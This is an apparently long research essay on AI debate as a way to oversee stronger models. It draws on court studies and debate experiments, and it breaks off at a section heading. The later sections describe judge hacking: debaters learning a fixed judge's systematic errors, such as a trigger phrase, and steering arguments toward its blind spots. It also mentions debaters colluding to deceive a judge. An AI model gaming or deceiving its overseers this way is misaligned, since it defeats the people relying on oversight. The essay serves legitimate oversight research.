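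Cross-examination also works only if the lawyer asks the right questions. Austin (2013), in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments*, gave 95 lawyers a summary of a case that depended on an intelligence test. When the test was unreliable, the lawyers rated its quality lower but did not write questions that would have exposed the problem. When the examiner's expectations could have biased the results, the lawyers did not rate the test's quality lower, although some wrote questions about the possible bias.

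Austin's second study removed the lawyers' lack of skill as an obstacle. Mock jurors watched a video of a civil trial in which the cross-examiner already knew the test's flaws and asked good questions. The questioning still did not help them judge whether the test was reliable or valid, whether it came from a lawyer or the trial judge. The first study points to a gap in lawyers' knowledge, but the second suggests that giving lawyers that knowledge would not have been enough to help these jurors.

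Cross-examination can damage an expert's credibility. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations of Forensic Science*, tested questions asking a forensic dentist, the main prosecution witness, how subjective the dentist's interpretations were and whether irrelevant information could have biased them. Jurors at a county courthouse found the dentist less credible. As with opposing experts, though, this helps the jury only if biased experts lose more credibility than careful ones.

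These experiments isolate the gap between debaters and judge better than court records do. But Kovera took part in many of them, so they are not fully independent of one another. Mock jurors also know that their verdict will not send anyone to prison, and they may concentrate less than real jurors. However, the flaws presented to jurors were ones taught in a first course on research methods. If jurors struggle with these even after a good explanation, they are unlikely to do better with flaws that experts find difficult.

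### Teaching trial judges some economics

Trial judges can be trained before a case begins, but jurors usually can't. Antitrust cases, which concern monopolies and other limits on competition, are a useful test of whether training helps, because the two sides often bring economists who disagree with each other. In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (2011), Michael Baye and Joshua Wright studied antitrust decisions by American federal trial judges and administrative judges between 1996 and 2006. Some of the judges had taken a course in basic economics.

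Baye and Wright used appeals as a rough sign of mistakes. Parties appealed more often when a decision depended on complex economic evidence. They appealed less often when the judge had economic training, but only in the simpler cases.

Appeals are a weak measure of accuracy because they depend on the amount of money at stake as well as the quality of the decision. The judges who took the course may also have differed from the others beforehand. If the training did cause the pattern, a short course can help a judge who knows slightly less than the experts, but not one who knows far less.

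## Where courts and AI debate are alike and where they differ

Similar defendants get different results with different lawyers, so verdicts depend partly on the advocate. It seems to follow that a judge of an AI debate will sometimes side with the more skilled debater even when that debater is wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compares AI debate to a judicial process, in which opposing parties try to persuade someone who wasn't there and doesn't know what happened. The comparison is natural, but it may not hold in several respects.

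### Two copies of one model

Philadelphia's public defenders worked in pairs, on salary and with investigators, while most appointed lawyers worked alone for a flat fee. An AI developer can avoid a gap like that by giving both sides the same model, documents and computing budget.

Michael and colleagues suggest this after discussing the usual complaints about adversarial courts. Critics say that the better advocate's tricks can decide a case, that prosecutors have more money and the help of the police and forensic laboratories, and that lawyers hold back evidence to ambush each other. Michael and colleagues also consider the inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate investigates and presents the evidence. An AI magistrate would need training that directly rewarded it for seeking the truth, and debate exists because nobody knows how to train an AI that way.

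American criminal trials also leave a lot of room for a lawyer's skill. Anderson and Heaton point out that the defence often sees most of the government's witnesses for the first time at trial, so the lawyer has to improvise the cross-examination. In Michael and colleagues' debates, both sides could study the whole story before they wrote anything.

Even identical debaters can be unequal because they have different roles, such as speaking first or last. Carro and colleagues had four AI models debate 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with a weaker model as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings.

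Having both sides speak at once removes that advantage, but it is harder to remove the advantage of arguing for what you believe. Carro and colleagues first asked each model for its own view of every question and then had it argue both sides. All four models were more persuasive when they defended the view they already held. That helps the honest side whenever the model is right. But two copies of a model share the same beliefs, so if the model is wrong, the copy defending the correct answer has to argue against its own view while the other argues sincerely for the mistake. The wrong side would then have an edge, even between equally able debaters, on the questions where people most need help.

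This is an extrapolation, because the questions had no agreed answers and the experiment couldn't measure accuracy. The evidence on persuasion is also mixed, since another model that compared single arguments outside the debates tended to prefer the ones that went against the debater's beliefs.

Training can unbalance the roles too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Google model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. In early runs the critic won on almost every problem, until the researchers limited the length of its criticisms. So we can infer little about AI debate from the size of the gap in Philadelphia, but a developer who uses two copies of a model still has to check that neither role is easier to win.

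### Evidence that nobody finds

Preparation seems to explain much of the Philadelphia results. Anderson and Heaton reviewed 40 death-penalty cases in which courts had ruled that the city's appointed lawyers were ineffective, and found the same failure to prepare. One lawyer never met the client before the trial and could remember only one phone call, which lasted less than half an hour. In another case, the whole defence at the sentencing stage filled four pages of transcript.

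Unlike a lawyer, an AI debater has no fee to protect and no other clients waiting, but it can still overlook something decisive. Michael and colleagues' human debaters did, even with the full text in front of them. Judges got 16% of the debates wrong, and in 46% of those, the honest side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. That means about 7 in every 100 debates had both a wrong verdict and such an omission. Michael and colleagues expect these mistakes to become rarer as debaters improve.

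Copying the model may not help here, because two copies are likely to miss the same things. In the robbery example, they would be like a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who both fail to contact the shop. In two of the five pairings Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic was about as bad as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and adding it didn't help. Court studies can't measure this kind of failure, because comparing two groups of lawyers detects only the mistakes that one group makes more often than the other.

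### Bargains that no judge weighed

In 2012 the US Supreme Court called criminal justice "for the most part a system of pleas, not a system of trials." Anderson and Heaton quote this because pleas may account for much of the difference they found. Public defenders' clients pleaded guilty 21 percentage points more often, but the share convicted of something was almost the same. So those who went to trial must have been convicted less often, though not necessarily because their lawyers argued better.

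Some rough arithmetic shows why. Among defendants assigned to appointed counsel, 28% pleaded guilty and another 52% were found guilty without a plea, so about 72% of those who didn't plead guilty were convicted. Suppose public defenders' only effect was to persuade another 21% of all defendants to plead guilty, and all of them would have lost at trial. The conviction rate for the rest would fall to 61%, even if every remaining trial ended as before.

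AI debate in its usual form has no equivalent of a plea bargain. A plea bargain can leave both sides better off than a trial, since the defendant avoids the risk of a life sentence and the prosecutor avoids the risk of an acquittal. The usual AI debate is zero-sum, so any deal that helped one debater would hurt the other.

Plea bargaining does support the comparison in part. A prosecutor has reason to offer a better deal to a defense lawyer who would do well at trial, so the terms of some pleas probably depend partly on how persuasive each side would be to a jury. But the public defenders also spent many hours winning the trust of frightened young clients, and an AI debater has no client to persuade.

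### Whether a different verdict is a better one

Anderson and Heaton estimate that 270 fewer defendants would have been convicted of murder if public defenders had represented all 2,459 who had appointed counsel. Nobody knows how many of those 270 were innocent. In AI debate terms, a lawyer defending a guilty client who denies the crime is arguing for the dishonest side. Better defence lawyers help the honest side in some cases and the dishonest side in others, and researchers can rarely tell which from court records.

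Most AI debate experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often the honest side wins. But Michael and colleagues found that some of their questions were ambiguous and some of the answers marked correct were wrong.

The comparison is still useful without this information, because court studies can show that verdicts depend partly on the advocate, and therefore that some verdicts are wrong. But they can't show whether better advocates on both sides would make verdicts more accurate, which is what supporters of AI debate need to know.

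The burden of proof also affects when a better lawyer changes the decision. Suppose a jury convicts only if it thinks guilt is at least 95% likely, which is odds of 19 to 1, and a better defence lawyer halves the odds of guilt. If the odds start at 30 to 1, the better lawyer brings them down to 15 to 1 and wins an acquittal. A debate judge who picks the likelier answer would choose "guilty" with either lawyer. If the odds start at 1.5 to 1, the better lawyer brings them down to 0.75 to 1. That would change the debate judge's decision but not the jury's, because the jury would have acquitted anyway.

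Criminal verdicts therefore reveal most about the effect of skill when the evidence points strongly towards guilt. AI debate depends on how much skill matters when the two answers look about equally likely. Civil trials are a closer match, because the court usually has to decide only which side is more likely to be right, but courts rarely assign civil lawyers by rotation.

### The cases that reach a courtroom

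Trials are also an unusual sample of disputes. Two sides who expect the same result can settle and save the cost of a trial, so the disputes that go to trial tend to be close. According to *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), George Priest and Benjamin Klein predicted that each side would have a 50% chance of winning a case that goes to trial. Juries convicted in about half of the felony trials that Shinall analysed, which is close to that prediction.

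A lawyer's skill changes more verdicts when cases are close. An advantage of 77 Elo points, roughly the figure for murder convictions in Philadelphia, raises a 50% chance of winning to 61% but a 90% chance only to 93%. If cases that go to trial are closer than ordinary disputes, evidence from trials may overstate how much the advocate matters in those disputes. Evidence from serious cases may overstate it too. California Policy Lab's *Are Public Defenders Better at Indigent Defense than Court-Appointed Attorneys?*, a summary of Shem-Tov's San Francisco research, reports that the type of lawyer made more difference in more serious cases.

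This objection is weaker than it looks, because AI debate is meant for hard questions too. A judge who finds a question easy doesn't need a debate to settle it. Michael and colleagues used only questions that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story.

### Why courts may understate the problem

The differences so far mostly suggest that courts exaggerate the danger, but others suggest that courts understate it. Lawyers and trial judges had the same training, and many trial judges used to be lawyers. Jurors know less law, but they are as good as most lawyers at judging whether a witness is lying or an alibi makes sense. Nothing comparable limits the gap between AI debaters and a human judge, which could widen with each new model.

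Jurors may also be outmatched in a different way from people judging AI debates, since jurors mostly lack facts rather than ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate helped a weaker model acting as judge when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the results were mixed. A person supervising a far more capable AI system will often be in that second position.

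*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested debaters and judges of varying ability. It found that the judge's results improved with its own general ability, while the debaters' ability made little difference. This is encouraging for developers who can train a better AI judge, but they can't improve human judges in the same way. The experiment also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Two copies of one model may find that easier than two lawyers with different clients, so using copies to make the debaters equal could create a new risk.

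Courts do at least provide evidence about human judges, and model judges may be a poor substitute for them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people answered questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries more accurately after a debate, but most of the weaker models did not improve reliably.

Lawyers also get little chance to learn one jury's weaknesses, because each jury goes home after one verdict and what worked on it may not work on the next. Even the Philadelphia lawyer with the most murder appointments shortly before the rotation began handled only 62 cases in two years. A developer can put a model through thousands of debates in front of the same unchanging judge and reward whatever wins.

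Finally, courts have protections that a bare AI debate lacks. A lawyer who knowingly lies to the court risks losing the right to practise. American federal rules also let a trial judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The mistakes researchers find in real trials happen despite these protections.

The main court findings differ a great deal in how much they can tell us about AI debate:

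| Court finding | Gap it concerns | How far it carries over to AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia public defenders reduced life sentences by 62% (Anderson and Heaton) | Between the debaters | Partly. Preparation matters in both settings, but pleas may explain much of the effect, and developers can use equal debaters. |
| San Francisco public defenders reduced convictions by 6% and prison sentences by 22% (Shem-Tov) | Between the debaters | Partly. The cases are more typical than murders, but the results also include pleas. |
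| Federal public defenders' clients got 16% shorter sentences (Iyengar), and each year of a lawyer's experience shortened sentences by 1.7% in Clark County (Abrams and Yoon) | Between the debaters | Weakly. Choosing the right answer is not much like setting a sentence. |
| The same lawyers did worse for appointed clients than for paying ones (Agan and colleagues), and flat fees led to more convictions (Lee) | Between the debaters | Well, as a warning. Equal ability is not enough without equal effort, though computing budgets are easier to equalise than lawyers' hours. |
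| Jurors' ratings of the prosecutor rose with convictions, but ratings made before the verdict did not (Shinall) | Between the debaters | Hardly at all. The verdict may have influenced the ratings. |
| Lawyers' skill seemed to affect which innocent people escaped execution (Harmon and Lofquist) | Between the debaters | Partly. The truth is the same in every case, but all of these people had already been wrongly convicted. |
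| Trial judges and juries agreed in 75% of trials (Eisenberg and colleagues) | Between debaters and judge | Weakly. Both may be wrong, and most of the evidence was not complex. |
| An opposing expert made mock jurors doubt sound and flawed science alike (Levett and Kovera) | Between debaters and judge | Well. The experimenters knew which science was sound, although the flaws were simpler than those an advanced AI system might hide. |
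| Mock jurors did better when the opposing expert demonstrated each flaw visually (Jones and Kovera) | Between debaters and judge | Promising, but it is a single experiment. |

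## How AI debate performs when the judge is weaker than the debaters

Court records rarely show what happens when both advocates are more capable than the person deciding the case, but AI researchers can set up such debates. In their experiments, debate helps a great deal when the judge lacks only a text that the debaters can quote. When the judge can see everything and still finds the problem too hard, debate sometimes helps, often makes no difference and occasionally makes the judge's decisions worse.

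### The experiments up to 2024

In two early tests that Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, people wrote arguments for competing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates made the judges more accurate.

Michael and colleagues found a clear benefit from debate a year later, with skilled human debaters and exchanges that could run for several rounds. The benefit disappeared when OpenAI's GPT-4 argued in place of the people. Judges were right after 78% of the AI debates and 80% of the AI consultancies. GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose the errors. In the AI consultancies, judges were right more often when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Human consultants defending the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time.

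The honest human debater had used the evidence poorly in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said the results support using debate for hard tasks once models are strong enough for it to matter, but that they covered only one domain.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same collection of stories and got much better debates out of AI models. Each debater wrote 16 drafts of an argument, and another model chose the most persuasive. The judges, who could not read the stories, gave the right answer this often:

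| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate gave the model judge about 60% of the improvement that reading the story would have brought.

Khan and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single consultant was more persuasive. Supporters of AI debate had predicted the first result, and the second fits their worry about relying on one expert.

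In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with a judge who could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was much less consistent. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies.

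### A missing text and a missing skill

An honest debater can help a judge who hasn't read a story by quoting the sentence that matters, and much of the benefit in the story experiments seems to depend on these quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them and left only the arguments, model judges became less accurate, because the dishonest side could invent things more easily. Accuracy was higher with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. Debaters limited to quotations were much like the sellers in Milgrom and Roberts's model, who can hide facts but cannot fake them.

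A judge who lacks ability, by contrast, may still be able to check a flaw that a critic points out. Suppose a program is meant to find the largest number in a list. It starts with 0 as its answer and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. This works on most lists, and a judge might approve it. A critic then suggests testing a list that contains only −3 and −5. The program returns 0, which isn't in the list. A judge who would never have thought of negative numbers can work through that example and see that the program is faulty.

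This judge couldn't find the error but could check it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* explains that, in that situation, disproving one small claim can substitute for disproving the whole answer.

Another judge may be unable to follow a program at all. When one debater says the program works and the other says it doesn't, this judge has to decide whom to believe. The debaters have no hidden text to quote, because the judge can already see the whole program. The critic can explain the objection in smaller steps and simpler words, but this only helps if the judge can follow at least one of the steps.

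Debate can also improve a judge's accuracy more when the judge can't see the text. A judge who hasn't read the story starts at close to 50% accuracy, while one who can see the whole problem may already be right most of the time.

### Separate ratings for judges and debaters

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how debate results change with the models' ability. They had language models of different strengths debate and judge, and gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. The ratings treat the judge as one player and the debaters as the other, so a judge rated level with the debaters is right half the time, and a higher-rated judge is right more often.

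Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected performance in a game to rise with general ability only in a middle range and to be flat on either side, because a model too weak to play the game wouldn't benefit from being slightly smarter, and one that already played perfectly couldn't improve. In the middle range, the slope of the line shows how much a point of general ability adds to performance in the game.

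Engels and colleagues found that the line for judges rose on questions about common misconceptions, while the line for debaters was nearly flat. The results were much the same on questions about stories and on logic puzzles. On a fourth set, of yes-or-no questions, both lines were mostly flat. Each set had only 20 questions.

The flat line for debaters doesn't show that a skilled liar gains nothing against a weak opponent, because the same model argued both sides. Any extra skill went to both the honest and the dishonest side, so the effects could cancel out. The rising line for judges is also hard to interpret, because a smarter model is more likely to know already that a popular belief is false, so it might have done better even without a debate.

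The study's best-known figure for debate is a 51.7% chance of successful oversight when the supervised system is 400 points more capable than the original judge. The figure assumes supervision in steps, where a trusted model judges a slightly stronger one, which then judges a stronger one still, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. For example, if two steps each succeed 72% of the time, both succeed about 52% of the time. Engels and colleagues tried different numbers of steps and used the number that gave the best chance of success.

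At the same 400-point gap, debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates. The chance of success was between 9.4% and 13.5% in three other games, which involved finding a secret killer, spotting sabotaged code and stopping a simulated AI escape. Debate's higher rate doesn't show that it works better, because a judge who guessed would almost never win those games.

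The figure also assumes that the lines stay straight at abilities nobody tested. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The calculation also assumes that mistakes at one step don't make mistakes at the next more likely. The figure is a projection across a large gap, and real debates could turn out better or worse.

### Five pairs of models

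Elasky and colleagues (2026) gave the judge both the problem and the proposed answer, so its only disadvantage was ability. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, and another, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with it. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles that require working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid.

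The comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic.

Accuracy would have been a misleading measure here. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate but hasn't caught a single mistake. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a score called F1, which they calculated separately for right and wrong solutions:

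F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

In the score for right solutions, approving a right solution is a hit, approving a wrong one is a false alarm, and rejecting a right one is a miss. The judge who approves everything scores 140 ÷ 170, or 0.82, on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones. The average of the two, called macro-F1, is 0.41, or 41 on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro-F1 is high only if the judge can recognise both right and wrong solutions.

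Debate improved the score in three of the five pairings. The percentages in brackets in the table are the share of problems each model could solve alone. The Qwen models come from Alibaba, gpt-oss from OpenAI, Gemini from Google and Opus from Anthropic.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
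| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

The two changes close to zero could easily be due to chance. The first gain depended partly on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, it shrank to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the safer estimate.

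The size of the gap in ability between debater and judge does not explain these results. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved five times as many puzzles as its judge, while the largest Qwen model was only modestly better than its judge at programming, yet both judges gained 14 points from debate. The gpt-oss judge gained nothing, although the gap between it and its debater was almost the same as in the first Qwen pairing.

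### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions that held in all three successful pairings and failed in both of the others:

- The critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution.
- The judge treated what the critic said as a claim to check, instead of as testimony to summarise.

Debate can fail even when the debaters are better at checking solutions than at finding them. The debating models, including those in the two pairings where debate failed, solved between 60% and 74% of the problems but could tell whether a solution was right 76% to 91% of the time. In the two failed pairings, the judge could already check solutions about as well as the critic. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither could help its judge much.

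To test the second condition, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts for signs that the judge had worked through the solution itself. In the successful pairings, judges did this in 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts after full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. Adding a critic seems to have made these two judges check less of the work themselves.

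The evidence is weaker for the second condition than for the first, because the two held or failed together in every pairing. In the successful pairings, the judge's final score was within 3 points of the critic's, so a judge who copied the critic would have done about as well. But copying works only while the critic is trying to be right, and this critic had no assigned side and was free to agree with a good solution. A judge who copied a dishonest critic would repeat its lies, so checking matters more in a real contest than these scores suggest.

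Debate helped mostly by getting judges to reject wrong solutions. It reduced the share of wrong solutions they approved by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the share of correct solutions they rejected. When judges heard only the proposer defend its work, they were more inclined to agree, whether or not the work was correct. A single objection from a critic that the judge could test, such as an input that makes the program fail, gave the judge a reason to reject the solution.

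Debate's extra computing power does not appear to fully explain why the critic helped, because adding a second independent consultant on the programming tasks did not close the gap. The second consultant gave another defence of an answer rather than checking one as the critic did.

Later rounds added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of verdicts. Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after only one or two rounds. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which the debaters narrow a dispute step by step until the judge can settle it. These debates worked because the critic raised one good objection, so they offer little evidence about the long chains of argument that would let a judge decide questions far beyond its own ability.

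The two conditions are only a promising hypothesis, because the evidence comes from five pairings. They also hold for the most capable pairings, so general ability might explain the results instead. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking both conditions on the kind of problem at hand before relying on debate. A developer can do that for programs with known answers, but it will be much harder for the questions debate is meant for, which nobody can answer yet.

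### People judging unfamiliar science

Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues tested human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. One statement in each pair was true and the other was false but plausible. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were non-expert members of the public, recruited online.

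Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, but the consultant still raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Guessing between the two answers would give 50% on average, and 57.6% is not far above that. Of the 92 judges, 53 were right, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The judges started at 41.3%, which is below chance, so some of the 16-point rise might only be recovery from an unlucky start.

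The low scores are partly due to how the researchers chose their sample. Before the specific question, each person chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably also doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The researchers wanted about half the judges to start with the false general belief, so if one group was too large, they removed some of its responses at random.

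Balancing the number of people who started with true and false beliefs kept those who already knew the subject from making the debates look more effective than they were. It also let the researchers see whether debate corrected false beliefs and whether it talked people out of true ones. The debate group was well balanced, with 47 people who held the true belief and 45 who held the false one. The consultancy group was less balanced, with 48 and 32.

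The two halves of the debate group ended up far apart:

| General belief before the debate | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| True (47 people) | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False (45 people) | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Everyone (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Debate more than doubled the accuracy of judges who started with a false belief, but they were still wrong more often than right. Overall accuracy depends heavily on how many judges started with the true belief. If each group's final accuracy had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have been about 65% with 80% of judges starting with the true belief, and about 50% with only 20%.

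The people who changed their minds are better evidence that debate helped. After debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one (35% of those who started out wrong), and four switched from right to wrong (11% of those who started out right). If people had been guessing again, the two rates would have been about equal. They were about equal after consultancy, where 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

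Another 232 people read a debate and gave their own verdicts before joining a panel to discuss it. With them included, there were 324 judges, and their accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Judges guessing by coin toss would reach 59% only about once in 1,000 tries, so the benefit is probably real, but it is modest.

The effect in the science debates is much smaller than in the story experiments, where Khan and colleagues reported 88% accuracy for human judges. Those judges had trained for the task, had no strong beliefs about an unfamiliar story, and could rely on verified quotations. In the science debates, a debater could cite a law or a test flight and the judge had no way to look it up. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each of these factors mattered, but judges in the story debates were less accurate when the quotations were removed.

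### Model judges with the same science questions

Carro and colleagues also gave the science debates to AI judges. Most of these already knew many of the answers:

| Judge | Right answers before the debate | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
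| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, were statistically significant. Gemma had answered most of the questions correctly on its own, but did no better than guessing after reading the debates. If a judge is weak enough, a fluent argument for a false answer can make it less accurate, even when it also reads an equally fluent argument for the true answer.

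Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the gap between debaters and judge is moderate, because a judge nearly as good as the debaters has little to learn from them and a much weaker one can't tell which of them is right. Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when nothing was hidden from the judge. But human judges improved in the science debates, where they probably faced the largest gap of all. People and models also differ in other ways. For example, a model trained to answer questions may have had little practice at judging arguments.

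They also instructed the models to hold a true or a false belief about the subject, to make them more like the human judges. Debate slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy when its assigned belief was true (from 91% to 93%) and lowered it when the belief was false (from 13% to 8%). Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions asked the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

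The two conditions from the programming and puzzle experiments may help explain the mixed results. A judge can trace a program on a troublesome input, but it can't work out by reasoning alone whether a particular law existed in 1973. Unless it already knows, it can only choose the story that sounds more plausible.

### What happens when the debaters are unequal

Most of this evidence concerns the gap between debaters and judge. Carro and colleagues kept the debating model the same and changed the judge. Elasky and colleagues compared five pairings in which one model was both proposer and critic. Engels and colleagues had one model argue both sides and varied its ability and the judge's. Michael and colleagues changed both debaters at once when they replaced GPT-4 with people. Kenton and colleagues varied the strength of the debaters and whether the judge could see the text.

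Khan and colleagues also varied the skill gap between the debaters. They entered 20 debaters in a tournament, each based on one of four language models. Some chose among several drafts of an argument, and some revised their drafts after reading criticism. Each debater faced four opponents and argued both sides of every question, so the researchers could give it separate Elo ratings for defending right answers and wrong ones.

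The same model was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for models that were more persuasive overall. The formula for lawsuits adds the advantages from truth and skill together. In these experiments, extra skill seems to have helped the honest side more than the dishonest one, so the formula may underestimate the honest side's chances in debates like these.

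When both debaters were copies of the strongest model, a model judge chose the right answer 76% of the time, and human judges did so 88% of the time. These rates mean that arguing for the right answer gave a debater an advantage of about 200 Elo points with the model judge and nearly 350 with the human judges. If the effects of skill and truth simply added up, a dishonest debater would need to be that many points more skilled than its opponent to win half its debates. The honest debater's advantage therefore depends on the judge, and with a weaker judge it makes up for a smaller gap in skill.

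Longer debates also affected the judges differently. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker model judge, became clearly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate. Giving debaters more time to explain themselves may therefore confuse a weak judge, even if it helps a strong one.

Part of the honest side's advantage may have come from the debaters' reluctance to lie. All four models had been trained in ways that tend to make models honest, and Khan and colleagues noticed that the models often conceded when assigned a wrong answer. To reduce this, the researchers rewrote the instructions and used the most plausible wrong answers, but they could not be sure that debate would work with deceptive models. Training a model to win debates would discourage it from conceding.

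## Whether debaters learn to exploit the judge's mistakes

Most of the debaters described so far were ordinary language models instructed to argue, and they had not been trained on the verdicts of the judge they faced. Elasky and colleagues left open whether the benefits they measured would survive such training, which is central to the 2018 proposal. A model that debates thousands of times in front of one judge will learn what that judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. Winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

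### Why a consistent mistake is worse than a random one

Two judges could each approve 2% of wrong answers for different reasons. One might do so at random, when its attention lapses. The other might approve any wrong answer containing the words "by a standard result", which appear in 2% of them. A researcher who tested both judges on ordinary answers would find them equally reliable.

Suppose a dishonest debater writes 50 drafts and submits the one most likely to win. This doesn't help against the distractible judge, because every wrong draft has the same 2% chance of winning. Against the predictable judge, the debater needs only one draft with the magic words, and the chance that at least one of the 50 has them is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

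Training has a larger effect because it makes the words more common. If the odds of using them start at 1 to 49 and each round of training raises those odds by 10%, they are even after 41 rounds and 49 to 1 after 82. By then the judge, which hasn't changed, approves 98% of wrong answers.

Debaters may also learn tricks like this more easily than they learn the task. Kenton and colleagues observe that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the problem. When they trained models on fewer mathematics problems, the models' ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than their ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem.

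### Steering the debate towards a blind spot

An opponent should make judge hacking harder, since it can point out that the "standard result" doesn't exist. But the opponent can't help if the judge also gets the correction wrong. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots.

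The ledger of a million payments shows how this could work. Suppose the ledger is handwritten, the judge always reads a 7 as a 1, and one payment is 700. Alice reports a total that is 600 too low and puts the whole error in that payment. Bob correctly follows the error through all 20 halvings. The judge looks up the payment, reads "100" and rules for Alice. Bob can protest that the first digit is a 7, but Alice will deny it and the judge will still read it as a 1.

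Bob lost even though he played perfectly. If the judge had instead misread one payment in 1,000 at random, Alice would have won one time in 1,000, wherever she put her error. A judge's average accuracy on simple claims is therefore a poor guide to its reliability in a debate, which depends more on whether a dishonest debater can steer the debate to a claim that the judge gets wrong.

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata make this argument about debates that repeatedly break a claim into smaller ones. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, they show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and urgently call for solutions such as diverse juries. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often debaters would find these errors. The debates about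 scientific discoveries couldn't measure that either, because the researchers assigned each debater a fixed statement instead of letting it search for one the judge would get wrong.

### Rhetoric that moves human verdicts

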